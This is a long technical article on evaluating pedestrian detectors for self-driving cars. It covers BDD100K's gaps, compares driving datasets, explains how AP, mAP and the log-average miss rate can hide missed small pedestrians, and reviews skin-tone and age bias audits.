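The first gap is distance, because BDD100K's boxes give sizes only in pixels. The blog post announcing the dataset, *BDD100K* (Yu, 2018), describes video from single cameras and leaves lidar, radar and stereo cameras to future work. Without those sensors, an evaluator can only estimate distance from the size of the box. *Telescope* (2026), a paper on detecting very distant objects, estimates it from the object's height in the image, an average real height for its class, and the camera's focal length, which is 3,304 pixels in the dataset that *Telescope* uses.

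The focal length of BDD100K's cameras is uncertain. In 2021 a user of the BDD100K forum asked whether the camera intrinsics, which include the focal length, were available, and mentioned seeing them in an older format of the dataset. The forum lists no reply. In a 2020 reply on the same forum, someone said the camera was an iPhone 5 on the dashboard, but *Neural Network Generalization* describes a variety of cameras and image-processing methods. Tens of thousands of drivers are unlikely to have owned the same phone, so it would be risky to assume a single focal length for every clip.

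The resulting errors could be large. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a box 40 pixels tall could be the 1.7-metre adult from the earlier example at 42 metres, or a one-metre child at only 25 metres. If the focal length were 1,200 pixels, the adult would be 51 metres away.

BDD100K's original labels don't include age either, so they can't be used to check whether a detector misses children more often than adults. Other researchers have since added age and skin-tone labels to some of the images. Many other pedestrian datasets also lack age labels. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) found no labels for children, elderly people or wheelchair users in three widely used pedestrian datasets, and used the more specialised BGVP dataset to train its pedestrian detector for traffic signals.

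It is also hard to tell whether a pedestrian was in the car's path. BDD100K marks the road area the car can drive on, and an evaluator might count a pedestrian as in the path if the bottom of their box falls inside that area. But annotators treated an occupied part of a lane as not drivable, so someone standing directly in front of the car may fall just outside the marked area. A single frame also can't show whether a person at the kerb is about to step out. The car's own movement is only roughly known. Yu explained in reply to a question on the project's forum (Gabriele, 2020, *GPS coordinates annotation*) that the phones logged their position once a second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time.

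The last gap is geographic. The map in Yu and colleagues' paper and its caption place the clips in the United States, although the paper also mentions scenes "across the world". A detector's score on BDD100K therefore doesn't measure how well it would handle auto-rickshaws in Hyderabad or left-hand traffic in London. The organisers of the dataset's 2018 challenges recognised this problem and used data from China to test some models trained on American images.

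### How other driving datasets fill the gaps

Several datasets include lidar, so an evaluator can work out how far away a missed pedestrian was. KITTI was an early example, but its recordings come from one German city in daylight. nuScenes covers Boston and Singapore, including night and rain, and labels children separately from adults. Waymo Open includes data from five lidars, but Waymo limited the range of the main one to 75 metres and the others to 20 metres in the released data. That range is enough to study pedestrians on city streets, but barely enough on a motorway.

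nuScenes and Waymo Open have much less footage than BDD100K. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026), which compares dozens of driving datasets, lists 5.6 hours for nuScenes, 11.3 for Waymo Open and 1,111 for BDD100K. The difference in labeled data is smaller than these figures suggest, because BDD100K has detection boxes on only one frame per clip. But having less footage still limits variety. A 20-second scene may contain hundreds of boxes around the same few pedestrians, which are much less informative than boxes around hundreds of different people.

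The largest recent releases cover far more places but usually lack hand-drawn boxes. CROWD links to 36,204 hours of dashcam video from 238 countries and territories, with boxes generated by a YOLO detector. NVIDIA's Physical AI dataset, released in 2025, has camera and lidar data from 25 countries. *ReDrive* (2026), which uses it to train a driving model, reports 306,152 clips of 20 seconds, while NVIDIA now lists 310,895, of which 163,850 include radar. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) lists no object classes for the dataset because none were available at the time of writing. TrustThink's *Physical AI Autonomous Vehicles*, a short catalogue entry, mentions machine-generated annotations. The company NATIX may release a still larger collection. It is releasing multi-camera footage from 28 countries in stages, according to *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*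 (2026), but only the first 100 hours were public when that paper appeared.

Machine-made boxes are a poor basis for measuring missed pedestrians. If the labelling detector overlooks a small pedestrian at the end of a street, a tested detector with the same weakness is not penalized, while a better one that finds the pedestrian is marked as giving a false alarm. *Forecasting Pedestrian Trajectory with Machine-Annotated Training Data* (2019) ran a detector on 10,000 BDD100K clips to get pedestrians' movements over time. The resulting labels can be useful for training, but they leave out the pedestrians the detector missed. Labelling software can do better if it also uses lidar or later frames, in which the pedestrian is closer, but people would still need to check a sample before the labels were used for evaluation.

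Other new datasets focus on long range. *TruckDrive* (2026) presents 3,828 highway sequences for heavy vehicles, with labels for some objects as far as a kilometre away. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues, 2026) presents KITScenes Multimodal, recorded in European cities with lidar that reaches beyond 400 metres. The dataset's four benchmarks cover mapping, depth, driving and generating new views of a scene, but not object detection.

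Other datasets cover the behaviour of whole driving systems. *PAVE* (2025) contains over 100 hours of production cars driving themselves in China and the United States. The self-driving company Motional (2026) has released nuReasoning, a dataset for testing how driving models reason about unusual situations. These could help researchers study what a car does after it detects someone, but measuring a detector's miss rate still requires reliable boxes around people.

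The table compares the main options for testing pedestrian detection:

| Dataset and coverage | Sensors | Labels | A question an evaluator can study |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K: United States, day and night | One camera, phone GPS | Hand-drawn boxes on one frame per clip; tracks in 2,000 clips | How much does the miss rate rise at night? |
| KITTI: Karlsruhe, daytime | Stereo cameras, lidar | 2D and 3D boxes | How far away are the pedestrians a detector misses in daylight? |
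| CityPersons: Germany and neighbouring countries, daytime | Stereo cameras | Boxes for the whole body and the visible part | How does the miss rate change as more of a person is hidden? |
| EuroCity Persons: 31 cities in 12 European countries | One camera | Boxes around pedestrians and riders | Does a detector work equally well in different European cities? |
| nuScenes: Boston and Singapore, day and night | Six cameras, one lidar, five radars | 3D boxes in 23 classes | Does lidar or radar reveal pedestrians that the cameras miss? |
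| Waymo Open: San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View | Cameras, five lidars | 2D and 3D boxes with tracks | How soon does a detector find a pedestrian who comes into view within 75 metres? |
| Zenseact Open: 14 European countries | Camera, lidar | 2D and 3D boxes | At what distance do misses become common on European roads? |
| NVIDIA Physical AI (2025): 25 countries | Seven cameras, lidar, radar on about half the clips | Machine-made | Which places and conditions should annotators label next? |
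| TruckDrive (2026): US highways | Eleven cameras, ten lidars, ten radars | Boxes in nine classes, out to 1 km | How early does a detector find an object at highway speed? |
| KITScenes Multimodal (2026): European cities | Cameras, long-range lidar, radar | Detailed 3D maps | How accurate are distance estimates far ahead? |
| CROWD (2026): 238 countries and territories | One dashcam | Machine-made boxes and tracks | In which countries does a detector's output look unusual? |

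### Choosing a dataset for a particular car

An evaluator should start from where the car will drive and what could go wrong there. Kroth and colleagues propose a method for planning new recordings that can also guide the choice of test data. The evaluator lists the scenarios that matter in the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the roads, traffic, weather and other conditions it is meant to operate in. The evaluator then breaks those scenarios into elements, such as road layout and types of road user, and checks which elements the existing datasets cover. New recordings fill the gaps.

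An evaluator could use BDD100K to measure how much darkness hurts the detector of a robotaxi that will drive in a German city at up to 50 km/h, day and night. The effect might be larger or smaller on German streets and with the robotaxi's own cameras. EuroCity Persons would match the streets more closely, and Zenseact Open could add distances. To test for children who step out from between parked cars, the evaluator would probably have to stage trials with dummies, because ordinary recordings contain few such encounters and nobody should stage them with real children.

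Public maps can help find relevant scenes. Kroth and colleagues use OpenStreetMap to look up road layouts and Open-Meteo to estimate past weather, and warn that either source may be wrong for a particular moment. An evaluator could use the same approach to find BDD100K clips recorded near schools, since a rough GPS position is accurate enough for that. They would still have to check the images, because a clip recorded at night or during the holidays is unlikely to show children arriving for class.

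The choice also depends on how the developers trained the detector. If they used BDD100K's training split, a good score on its validation split shows that the detector works on new images from the same country and the same kind of camera. A different dataset is a harder and more informative test if its classes and labelling rules match closely enough. For example, BDD100K labels a cyclist as a rider and labels the bicycle separately, whereas KITTI has a single cyclist class. An evaluator who doesn't adjust for this may count labelling differences as detection errors.

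Before paying for a large new dataset, a developer can record a few thousand frames with the car's own cameras on its intended routes and label them by hand. Camera height matters as well as location. Kroth and colleagues point out that trucks and trams carry their sensors higher than cars do, and that algorithms trained on the view from a car may work less well at that height. Even a small sample can reveal such a problem before the developer relies on a score measured on footage from other vehicles.

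## How detections are scored and what an average hides

Running a standard detector on BDD100K's 10,000 validation images produces a single score, such as 31.04 out of 100. To calculate it, the scoring software averages over confidence thresholds, overlap thresholds and classes, and mixes objects of every size. Each step makes detectors easier to compare but can also hide missed pedestrians.

### From a ranked list to average precision

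The software scores one class at a time. It pools the detector's boxes from all the test images and sorts them by confidence. Then it goes down the list, matching each box to a labelled object that no earlier box has matched, and recalculates precision and recall after every box. Here is the calculation for six boxes and four labelled pedestrians, where a match needs an IoU of at least 0.5:

| Confidence | What the box surrounds | IoU | Outcome | Precision so far | Recall so far |
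|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Man close to the car | 0.91 | Match | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.88 | Woman at a bus stop | 0.78 | Match | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | Road sign | 0 | False alarm | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.62 | Teenager across the road | 0.64 | Match | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.45 | The same woman again | 0.55 | False alarm | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | Child far down the street | 0.52 | Match | 4/6 | 4/4 |

Precision drops at each false alarm and partly recovers at the next match. To smooth out these dips, the software replaces the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that level or any higher one. In this example the smoothed precision is 1 up to a recall of 50%, then 0.75 up to 75%, then 0.667. Average precision (AP) is the area under that curve:

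AP = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.667 = 0.854

Researchers call this AP50, after the IoU threshold of 0.50, and usually write it as a percentage, 85.4. COCO's software samples the precision-recall curve at 101 recall levels instead of measuring the exact area under it, so it would give 85.6.

The software uses confidence only to rank the boxes, so the child's box counts towards AP even though its confidence is 0.30. A car that discards boxes with confidence below 0.5 would miss the child, but its detector would still have an AP50 of 85.4.

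Published results show the same gap between AP and recall at a single confidence threshold. *DensePed-Lite*, by Wang and colleagues, presents a small detector with an AP50 of 62.1 on CityPersons but a recall of only 52.9%. Precision is never above 1, so AP50 can't exceed the detector's maximum recall. If both figures use an IoU of 0.5, the detector must reach a recall of about 62% at some lower confidence threshold, where it also raises more false alarms.

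AP and recall can rank two detectors in opposite orders. In the same comparison, Mamba-YOLO-T has a higher AP than YOLOv11n (37.8 against 36.1) but a slightly lower recall (50.8% against 51.3%). The recall gap is small, but an evaluator who looked only at AP would have expected Mamba-YOLO-T to find more pedestrians.

### Averaging over overlap thresholds

The COCO score is the average of AP at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In the example, AP falls from 85.4 at 0.50 to 50.0 at 0.75 and zero at 0.95, and the average across all ten thresholds is 44.8.

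The child's box passes only the loosest threshold, so it has little effect on this average. If the detector had missed the child completely, AP50 would have fallen by almost 17 points, but the ten-threshold average would have fallen only 1.7 points, from 44.8 to 43.1. Tightening the box around the man close to the car, whom the detector has already found, from an IoU of 0.91 to 0.96 would raise the ten-threshold average by 2.5 points, which is more than it gains from finding the child.

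Small boxes, which lose more overlap to an error of a few pixels, tend to fail the strict thresholds. If a box is *w* pixels wide and the prediction is *s* pixels too far to one side, the IoU is (*w* − *s*) ÷ (*w* + *s*). Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection*, a study based on the Caltech dataset, found that a typical pedestrian's box is 0.41 times as wide as it is tall. For boxes of that shape, a sideways shift of 5 pixels has these effects:

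| Height of the pedestrian | Width | IoU after the shift | COCO thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pixels | 12 pixels | 0.41 | 0 of 10 |
| 50 pixels | 21 pixels | 0.62 | 3 of 10 |
| 80 pixels | 33 pixels | 0.74 | 5 of 10 |
| 200 pixels | 82 pixels | 0.89 | 8 of 10 |

A detector whose boxes were all 5 pixels off could score no more than 50 on pedestrians 80 pixels tall, even if it found every one.

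nuScenes avoids this problem by matching 3D detections according to the distance between their centres on the ground. *BEVFormer Small*, a project page for a detector scored this way, explains that pedestrians take up so little ground that a small position error can leave no overlap at all. The nuScenes score averages over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. But the loosest limit would accept a detection that places a pedestrian on the pavement when they are standing in the car's lane.

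### What detectors score on BDD100K

Averaging AP over all the classes gives a detector's mAP. The official model zoo from BDD100K, a collection of trained detectors, gives the mAP of each one on the validation and test splits. The table adds two results from research papers, which cover only the validation split:

| Detector | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, shortest training | 31.04 | 29.78 |
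| The same detector, longest training | 32.49 | 31.86 |
| Cascade R-CNN with a ConvNeXt-S backbone, best in the zoo | 36.11 | 35.43 |
| Faster R-CNN with added context (2026) | 32.95 | – |
| InternImage-H (2022) | 38.8 | – |

The highest score comes from *InternImage* (2022), which describes a very large network pre-trained on 427 million images. The same network family reaches 65.0 on COCO's validation images, so comparing scores across datasets is of little use.

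In *Context-Aware Feature-Fusion for Co-occurring Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo (2026) modified Faster R-CNN to use nearby objects and the rest of the scene as clues to what a box contains. This raised its overall score from 31.02 to 32.95 and its small-object score from 12.12 to 14.73, which is still less than half the overall score. The modified detector scored 35.88 on medium objects and 54.94 on large ones.

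The score of 14.73 is an average over classes, and many of BDD100K's traffic lights and signs are small too. The score shows that the detector is weak on small objects in general, but it doesn't measure how many small pedestrians the detector misses.

### Averaging over classes

mAP gives every class the same weight, however many objects it contains. If trains are spread evenly across the splits, BDD100K's validation split has about 18 of them. Finding one more train could then raise AP for trains by about 5.6 points and mAP by 0.56. To gain as much from pedestrians, a detector would have to find nearly 700 more of the split's roughly 12,000. The tracking set is just as unbalanced, and the supplement to *BDD100K* lists only 34 individual trains in it, compared with 24,000 pedestrians.

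Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo report that their method recovers rare classes such as trains. Part of their gain in mAP may therefore come from a few objects unrelated to pedestrian safety.

Some papers leave pedestrians out of the average. *AurigaNet* (2026) presents a network that detects objects, lanes and drivable road. Its "traffic object detection" score on BDD100K covers only cars, buses, trucks and trains, the same four classes that an earlier network, YOLOP, used. *RMT-PPAD* (2025) combines those classes into a single "vehicle" category.

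The omission is easy to overlook on a leaderboard. Wizwand's *Traffic Object Detection on BDD100K (val)* lists AurigaNet with an mAP of 47.6, but AurigaNet could miss every pedestrian in the dataset and still get that score. Its lead over InternImage-H, which has an mAP of 38.8, therefore doesn't show that it's the better detector. HybridNets has a lower mAP of 44.7 but a much higher recall, 92.8% compared with AurigaNet's 75.9%. The leaderboard doesn't list confidence thresholds, so part of the difference in recall may come from different settings.

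Averaging over fewer classes can also give pedestrians more weight. Waymo's *2D Detection* challenge ranks detectors by the mean of their APs for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Pedestrians make up a third of that score, compared with a tenth on BDD100K. A detector can still offset a 3-point drop on pedestrians with a 3-point gain on vehicles.

### Averaging over sizes

COCO's software also calculates AP separately for small, medium and large objects, with boundaries at 32 by 32 and 96 by 96 pixels. When it scores one size group, it ignores labelled objects in the others, so they count as neither matches nor misses.

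A pedestrian of typical proportions counts as small below a height of about 50 pixels and as large above about 150 pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre adult is small beyond 34 metres and large within about 11 metres.

The score for small objects is itself an average. A pedestrian 48 pixels tall covers nine times as many pixels as one 16 pixels tall, and COCO counts both as small. Researchers working with aerial images use finer divisions. *ScopeMamba-YOLO* (2026) reports separate scores for objects of 2 to 8, 8 to 16 and 16 to 32 pixels on the aerial dataset AI-TOD. Evaluations of driving detectors could divide small pedestrians in the same way, provided each group still contained enough people.

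Rasch and Pai (2026), in *MicroVision*, provide separate results for pedestrians. They recorded street scenes in Gothenburg while walking or riding a bicycle or e-scooter, and trained three detectors on the images. They report AP on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Detector | Small pedestrians | Medium pedestrians | Large pedestrians | All pedestrians | All five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.279 | 0.559 | 0.726 | 0.499 | 0.580 |
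| YOLO11 | 0.442 | 0.645 | 0.769 | 0.597 | 0.687 |
| RF-DETR | 0.438 | 0.673 | 0.869 | 0.629 | 0.726 |

RF-DETR leads YOLO11 by almost 4 points over all classes, but YOLO11 is very slightly ahead on small pedestrians. An average for a single class can also hide poor results, as with Faster R-CNN, which scores 0.669 on cyclists as a whole but 0.093 on small ones.

These size bands aren't comparable with BDD100K's. Rasch and Pai's images are 1,920 pixels wide, so they tripled COCO's limits to 96 and 288 pixels a side. A "small" pedestrian in their results can be about 150 pixels tall, so Faster R-CNN's low score includes people who would count as medium on BDD100K.

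Rasch and Pai point out that distant road users usually pose less immediate risk of a collision. That is a fair reason to accept a lower score on pedestrians who appear small in the image for an e-scooter or a slow delivery robot, but a weaker one for a car on a fast road, which has to start braking while the pedestrian is still far away.

### The log-average miss rate

Pedestrian researchers often use a score based directly on misses. For each confidence threshold, they calculate the miss rate and the number of false alarms per image. They then take the miss rate at nine false-alarm rates, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 per image, and combine them:

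log-average miss rate = exp[(ln *m*₁ + ln *m*₂ + … + ln *m*₉) ÷ 9]

Here *m*₁ to *m*₉ are the nine miss rates. TU Delft, which hosts the EuroCity Persons benchmark, gives this formula and requires an IoU of 0.5 for a match. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) describes the standard Caltech evaluation, which also averages the miss rate over a fixed range of false alarms.

Suppose a detector's miss rates at the nine points are 60%, 50%, 42%, 35%, 30%, 25%, 20%, 16% and 12%. Its log-average miss rate is 28.6%, compared with an ordinary average of 32.2%. Because the formula averages logarithms, halving the miss rate at one point lowers the score by the same proportion whichever point it is. A fall from 12% to 6% counts as much as a fall from 60% to 30%, although the detector finds five times as many additional pedestrians in the second case.

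The score's advantage over AP is that it doesn't depend on how crowded the images are. Suppose a detector finds 80% of pedestrians and raises one false alarm in every two images. On CityPersons, with 7.0 people per image, its precision would be 5.6 ÷ 6.1, or 92%. On BDD100K, with 1.2 people per image, it would be 0.96 ÷ 1.46, or 66%. Its miss rate and false alarms per image are the same on both datasets.

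But the log-average miss rate averages over thresholds that a car may never use. At 30 frames a second, one false alarm per image means 30 every second, while 0.01 per image means one about every three seconds. A tracker can discard many false alarms that last a single frame, but probably not enough to make the higher rate usable. If the car could tolerate only 0.01 per image, the detector in the example would miss 60% of pedestrians, more than twice its log-average miss rate.

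### Pedestrians left out of the score

Researchers usually report the log-average miss rate on the reasonable subset, which contains only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible. For people of typical proportions, 50 pixels is also the upper limit of COCO's small size category, so this score leaves out almost exactly the pedestrians COCO counts as small.

In the Caltech recordings, the median pedestrian was 48 pixels tall, so the reasonable subset's 50-pixel minimum alone removes about half of the labelled boxes. Dollár and colleagues calculated that at 55 km/h a pedestrian 80 pixels tall is 1.5 seconds away and one 30 pixels tall is 4 seconds away, and concluded that detection between those sizes is essential for driving. By the same calculation, a pedestrian 50 pixels tall is about 2.4 seconds away, so the subset excludes pedestrians when the car has the most time to react.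 Some lower limit is sensible, because annotators had trouble identifying people under 30 pixels.

The occlusion limit excludes other dangerous cases. More than 70% of the pedestrians in the Caltech recordings were partly hidden in at least one frame. A child stepping out from between stopped cars, as in Santa Monica, would enter the subset only once most of their body was visible, and detecting them earlier would not improve a detector's score.

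TU Delft's leaderboard for EuroCity Persons shows how much these filters matter, though the benchmark sets its own limits for each subset. The top entry has a log-average miss rate of 4.2% on the reasonable subset, 9.5% on small pedestrians and 21.6% on occluded ones. On the "all" subset, it misses 13.9% by the same measure, more than three times its rate on the reasonable subset. The ranking of detectors can also change between subsets. Faster R-CNN does slightly better than F2DNet on the reasonable subset (10.1% against 10.7%) but worse on small pedestrians (19.6% against 17.5%).

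Benchmarks also use ignore regions, parts of an image where the scoring software counts neither misses nor false alarms. EuroCity's annotators marked them where people were too small or too close together to label individually. Without these regions, correctly detecting someone the annotators couldn't outline in a crowd would wrongly count as a false alarm.

EuroCity doesn't penalize a detector for missing people who are sitting, lying down or behind glass. That makes sense for customers in a café window, but the rule would also cover someone lying in the road, like the woman whom the Cruise robotaxi dragged. Before relying on a published score, an evaluator should check how many people the rules exclude and rescore the detector on those who could be in a car's path.

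### Two detectors with the same mAP

A hypothetical test set has 100 pedestrians, 40 of them small. Two detectors perform equally well on every other class, and neither labels background as a pedestrian. Both find all 60 larger pedestrians and give them higher confidence than the small ones.

Detector A draws boxes with an IoU of 0.77 around the larger pedestrians and finds 35 of the small ones. Detector B draws slightly tighter boxes around the larger pedestrians, with an IoU of 0.82, but finds only 5 of the small ones. Both detectors draw boxes with an IoU of 0.57 around the small pedestrians they find.

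| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Small pedestrians missed | 5 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Pedestrian AP, averaged over ten IoU thresholds | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Pedestrian AP75 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Pedestrian AP50 | 95.0 | 65.0 |
| AP for small pedestrians, averaged over ten IoU thresholds | 17.5 | 2.5 |

Detector A has an AP of 95 at the two loosest thresholds, 60 at the next four and zero at the rest, so its average is (2 × 95 + 4 × 60) ÷ 10 = 43. Detector B has an AP of only 65 at the two loosest thresholds, but its boxes are tighter, so it has 60 at the next five and zero at the rest. Its average is (2 × 65 + 5 × 60) ÷ 10 = 43. The detectors have equal APs for the other classes, so their mAP is the same, even though B misses seven times as many small pedestrians. If "small" means under 50 pixels tall, the reasonable subset doesn't distinguish them either, because both detect every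 pedestrian in it.

AP50 for pedestrians shows a 30-point gap between the detectors, but averaging AP50 over BDD100K's ten classes would shrink the gap to 3 points. Detector B could close the 3-point gap by gaining 3.3 points on each of the other nine classes. The score for small pedestrians is much harder to offset, and the number of misses is easier to interpret than any AP.

### When a single number is enough

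A shared score lets researchers compare work done years apart. The team behind BDD100K released its zoo of 300 trained models partly to "provide a common benchmark for comparison". Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo trained an unmodified Faster R-CNN that scored 31.02, compared with the official 31.04, which suggests they set up the training and scoring correctly. Their improved detector scored about 3 points below the best Cascade R-CNN in the zoo. This doesn't count against their method, since they were testing an addition to Faster R-CNN, but it matters to a developer choosing a detector.

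Agreeing on one score in advance also makes it harder to select flattering results. On Cityscapes, Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo's method lowered overall AP from 36.44 to 35.47 and AP for small objects from 12.03 to 11.19. Their discussion emphasises medium objects, where AP rose from 34.68 to 34.99, and measures of how well the detector handles objects that appear together. With enough size bands and special measures, almost any change to a detector will look like an improvement on one of them. Waymo guards against a related problem, tuning a detector to the test set, by limiting teams to three test submissions every 30 days.

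A single score such as mAP is most reliable for showing large differences between detectors tested on the same images, classes and rules. In Rasch and Pai's comparison, Faster R-CNN scored more than 10 points below the others overall and also came last on pedestrians in every size band. The smaller gap between RF-DETR and YOLO11 did not show which was better on small pedestrians. mAP is therefore reasonable for rejecting weak designs or noticing that a training run has gone wrong. To choose between two strong detectors for a car, a developer needs the miss rate for small pedestrians at the confidence threshold the car will use. BDD100K's model zoo includes its models' predictions, so anyone with the validation labels can calculate that miss rate without training a detector.

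## Breaking results down by person, pose and light

A detector that misses 6% of pedestrians overall may miss 5% of adults and 26% of children. Children are so rare in driving datasets that their higher miss rate barely affects the total. To find such gaps, researchers divide a test set into slices, such as children, people seen from the side or people at night, and calculate a miss rate for each. The calculation is simple, but getting reliable labels and working out why two slices differ are much harder.

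### How a slice audit works

Annotators first add the attribute, such as age, to the existing bounding boxes. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues labelled the age, sex, skin tone and means of transport of more than 90,000 people in six datasets, including BDD100K (*Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, 2023). They found that children and wheelchair users were extremely rare. These labels are based on appearance, so an annotator may mistake a short adult for a child or a tall twelve-year-old for an adult.

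To check the labels, two annotators work on the same people independently. Simple agreement is misleading when one group is rare. If each annotator labelled 97% of people as adults at random, they would still agree 94.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the annotators gave 99% of people the same label, κ would be (0.99 − 0.942) ÷ 0.058, or about 0.83. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) reached values between 0.80 and 0.93 for age and gender on four sets of driving images, and asked a third person to settle disagreements.

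The evaluator then runs the detector on whole images and counts the misses in each slice. When scoring children, the software treats adults as ignore regions, as Brandão (2019) did in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*. A slice's miss rate is easier to interpret than its average precision, because average precision also depends on false alarms. A false alarm on an object such as a postbox contains no person, so there is no natural way to assign it to an age or skin-tone group.

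A two-proportion z-test estimates whether chance could explain the difference between two miss rates, *m*₁ and *m*₂, in slices of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people:

z = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) ÷ √[*m*(1 − *m*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *m* is the miss rate of both slices combined, and a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In Li and colleagues' data, Faster R-CNN missed 26.06% of children and 5.24% of adults. The published percentages are consistent with about 591 children among 20,115 people, which gives a z of about 21. The test assumes that each person is an independent example, although people in the same image share lighting and a camera.

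Even a large z doesn't show what causes the gap. Children may also be smaller in the image, hidden more often, or more common on certain streets. The last step of an audit is to look for such confounders, which differ between the slices and also affect detection.

### Skin tone and the tightness of boxes

The best-known audit of BDD100K is *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019). They grouped people by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify how skin reacts to sunlight, counting types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker. They first tried to label every pedestrian, but the crops were often so small that an annotator would label the same person differently on different occasions, so they kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels.

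Few pedestrians pass that cutoff, and those who do tend to be close to the camera. In the training split, 4,979 people passed, about 6% of the labelled pedestrians. A pedestrian of typical proportions whose box covers 10,000 pixels is about 156 pixels tall, which puts a 1.7-metre adult about 11 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Three online workers judged each person in the training group, and at least two of them agreed on a skin tone for 3,513 people. The researchers labelled the validation split themselves and found 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

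Wilson and colleagues tested eight detectors trained on COCO, and later repeated the test without occluded people and on the training split. They also trained a detector on BDD100K and scored it separately by day and by night. The table gives average precision at the strict overlap threshold of 0.75 (AP75) and the looser one of 0.5 (AP50):

| Test | AP75, lighter | AP75, darker | AP50, lighter | AP50, darker |
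|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation split, eight detectors | 67.1 | 55.9 | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| Validation split, no occluded people | 74.6 | 62.1 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| Training split, eight detectors | 62.0 | 62.2 | 90.7 | 93.2 |
| Training split, no occluded people | 68.6 | 65.1 | 94.6 | 95.1 |
| Validation split by day, one detector | 63.9 | 58.4 | 91.8 | 91.0 |
| Validation split by night, one detector | 41.7 | 53.2 | 81.4 | 91.7 |

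The main result is the 11.2-point gap in AP75. At the looser threshold the gap was only 0.6 points, so the detectors found darker-skinned people about as well as lighter-skinned people but drew less accurate boxes around them. A box 156 pixels tall and 64 wide fails the stricter threshold if it is 10 pixels too far to one side. For a person 11 metres away, that is an error of about 11 centimetres, which would rarely change whether a car brakes.

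In the validation split, the gap was present by day and grew to 12.5 points when the researchers removed occluded people, so neither darkness nor occlusion explained it. The gap reversed at night, but the night images contained only 15 darker-skinned people, too few to support any conclusion.

Wilson and colleagues also examined whether training gave too little weight to darker-skinned people, who made up 22% of those labelled in the training split. They multiplied these people's contribution to the loss by 2, 3, 5 and 10. At a weight of 3, AP75 rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people, but it also rose from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people, so the gap shrank only from 6.3 to 5.1 points. Reweighting was an easy way to improve detection for both groups, but the imbalance in the loss seems to explain little of the gap.

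The most important check, in the paper's appendix, tested the eight detectors on BDD100K's training split. They were trained on COCO, so this split was new to them, and it has about seven times as many labelled people as the validation split. The AP75 gap disappeared on this larger set, then partly returned, at 3.5 points, when the researchers removed occluded people. The paper's main text describes the gap as persisting on the larger set, which is true only when occluded people are excluded. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that sampling error may have produced the validation result.

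Differences in labelling may also have contributed. BDD100K's boxes often include an umbrella or suitcase a person is carrying, while COCO labels these objects separately. A detector trained on COCO may therefore draw a box that fits the person well but fails the strict threshold. For one design of Faster R-CNN, the AP75 gap was 9.5 points after training on COCO and 6.3 after training on BDD100K. The smaller gap fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two training sets differ in many other ways.

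Li and colleagues reused the 3,513 skin-tone labels from the training split to test eight other models. At an IoU of 0.5, the average miss rates were almost equal, at 30.15% for lighter-skinned people and 29.71% for darker-skinned people. This agrees with Wilson and colleagues' AP50 results but isn't independent confirmation, because both teams used the same labels for the same people.

The small average difference also combines two opposite patterns. Four general object detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 2.5 points on average, and the difference was significant for three of them. Three of the four detectors designed for pedestrians missed darker-skinned people more often, while the fourth, PRNet, showed almost no difference. None of the differences for the pedestrian detectors was significant.

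Public accounts of this research have been less careful. An earlier version of Li and colleagues' study was titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023) lists an August news story reporting that driverless cars were worse at detecting children and dark-skinned people. The 2024 version of the study supports only the finding about children. Similar mistakes appear in research papers. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues' study of pose, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), cites Wilson and colleagues for 2.8% lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light. The 2.8-point gap comes from the whole validation split, and the darker-skinned group scored higher at night.

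The choice of images can even reverse the result. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) tested DETR, a transformer-based detector, on photographs with detailed skin-tone labels. DETR generally found a larger share of the lighter-skinned people than of the darker-skinned people. This reversed when the test included only photographs in which everyone had the same skin-tone label, so the other people in a photograph apparently affected the comparison.

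These studies give little reason to think that, among people close to the car, detectors miss those with darker skin more often. The question remains open for distant people, because about 94% of BDD100K's pedestrians were too small for Wilson and colleagues to label by skin tone.

### Detectors miss more children

The evidence on age is much stronger. Li and colleagues tested their eight detectors on CityPersons, BDD100K and the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons. They labelled only people in the reasonable subset, who are at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible:

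| Detector | Children missed | Adults missed | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 42.47% | 12.64% | 29.83 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 44.33% | 14.36% | 29.97 | 3.1 |
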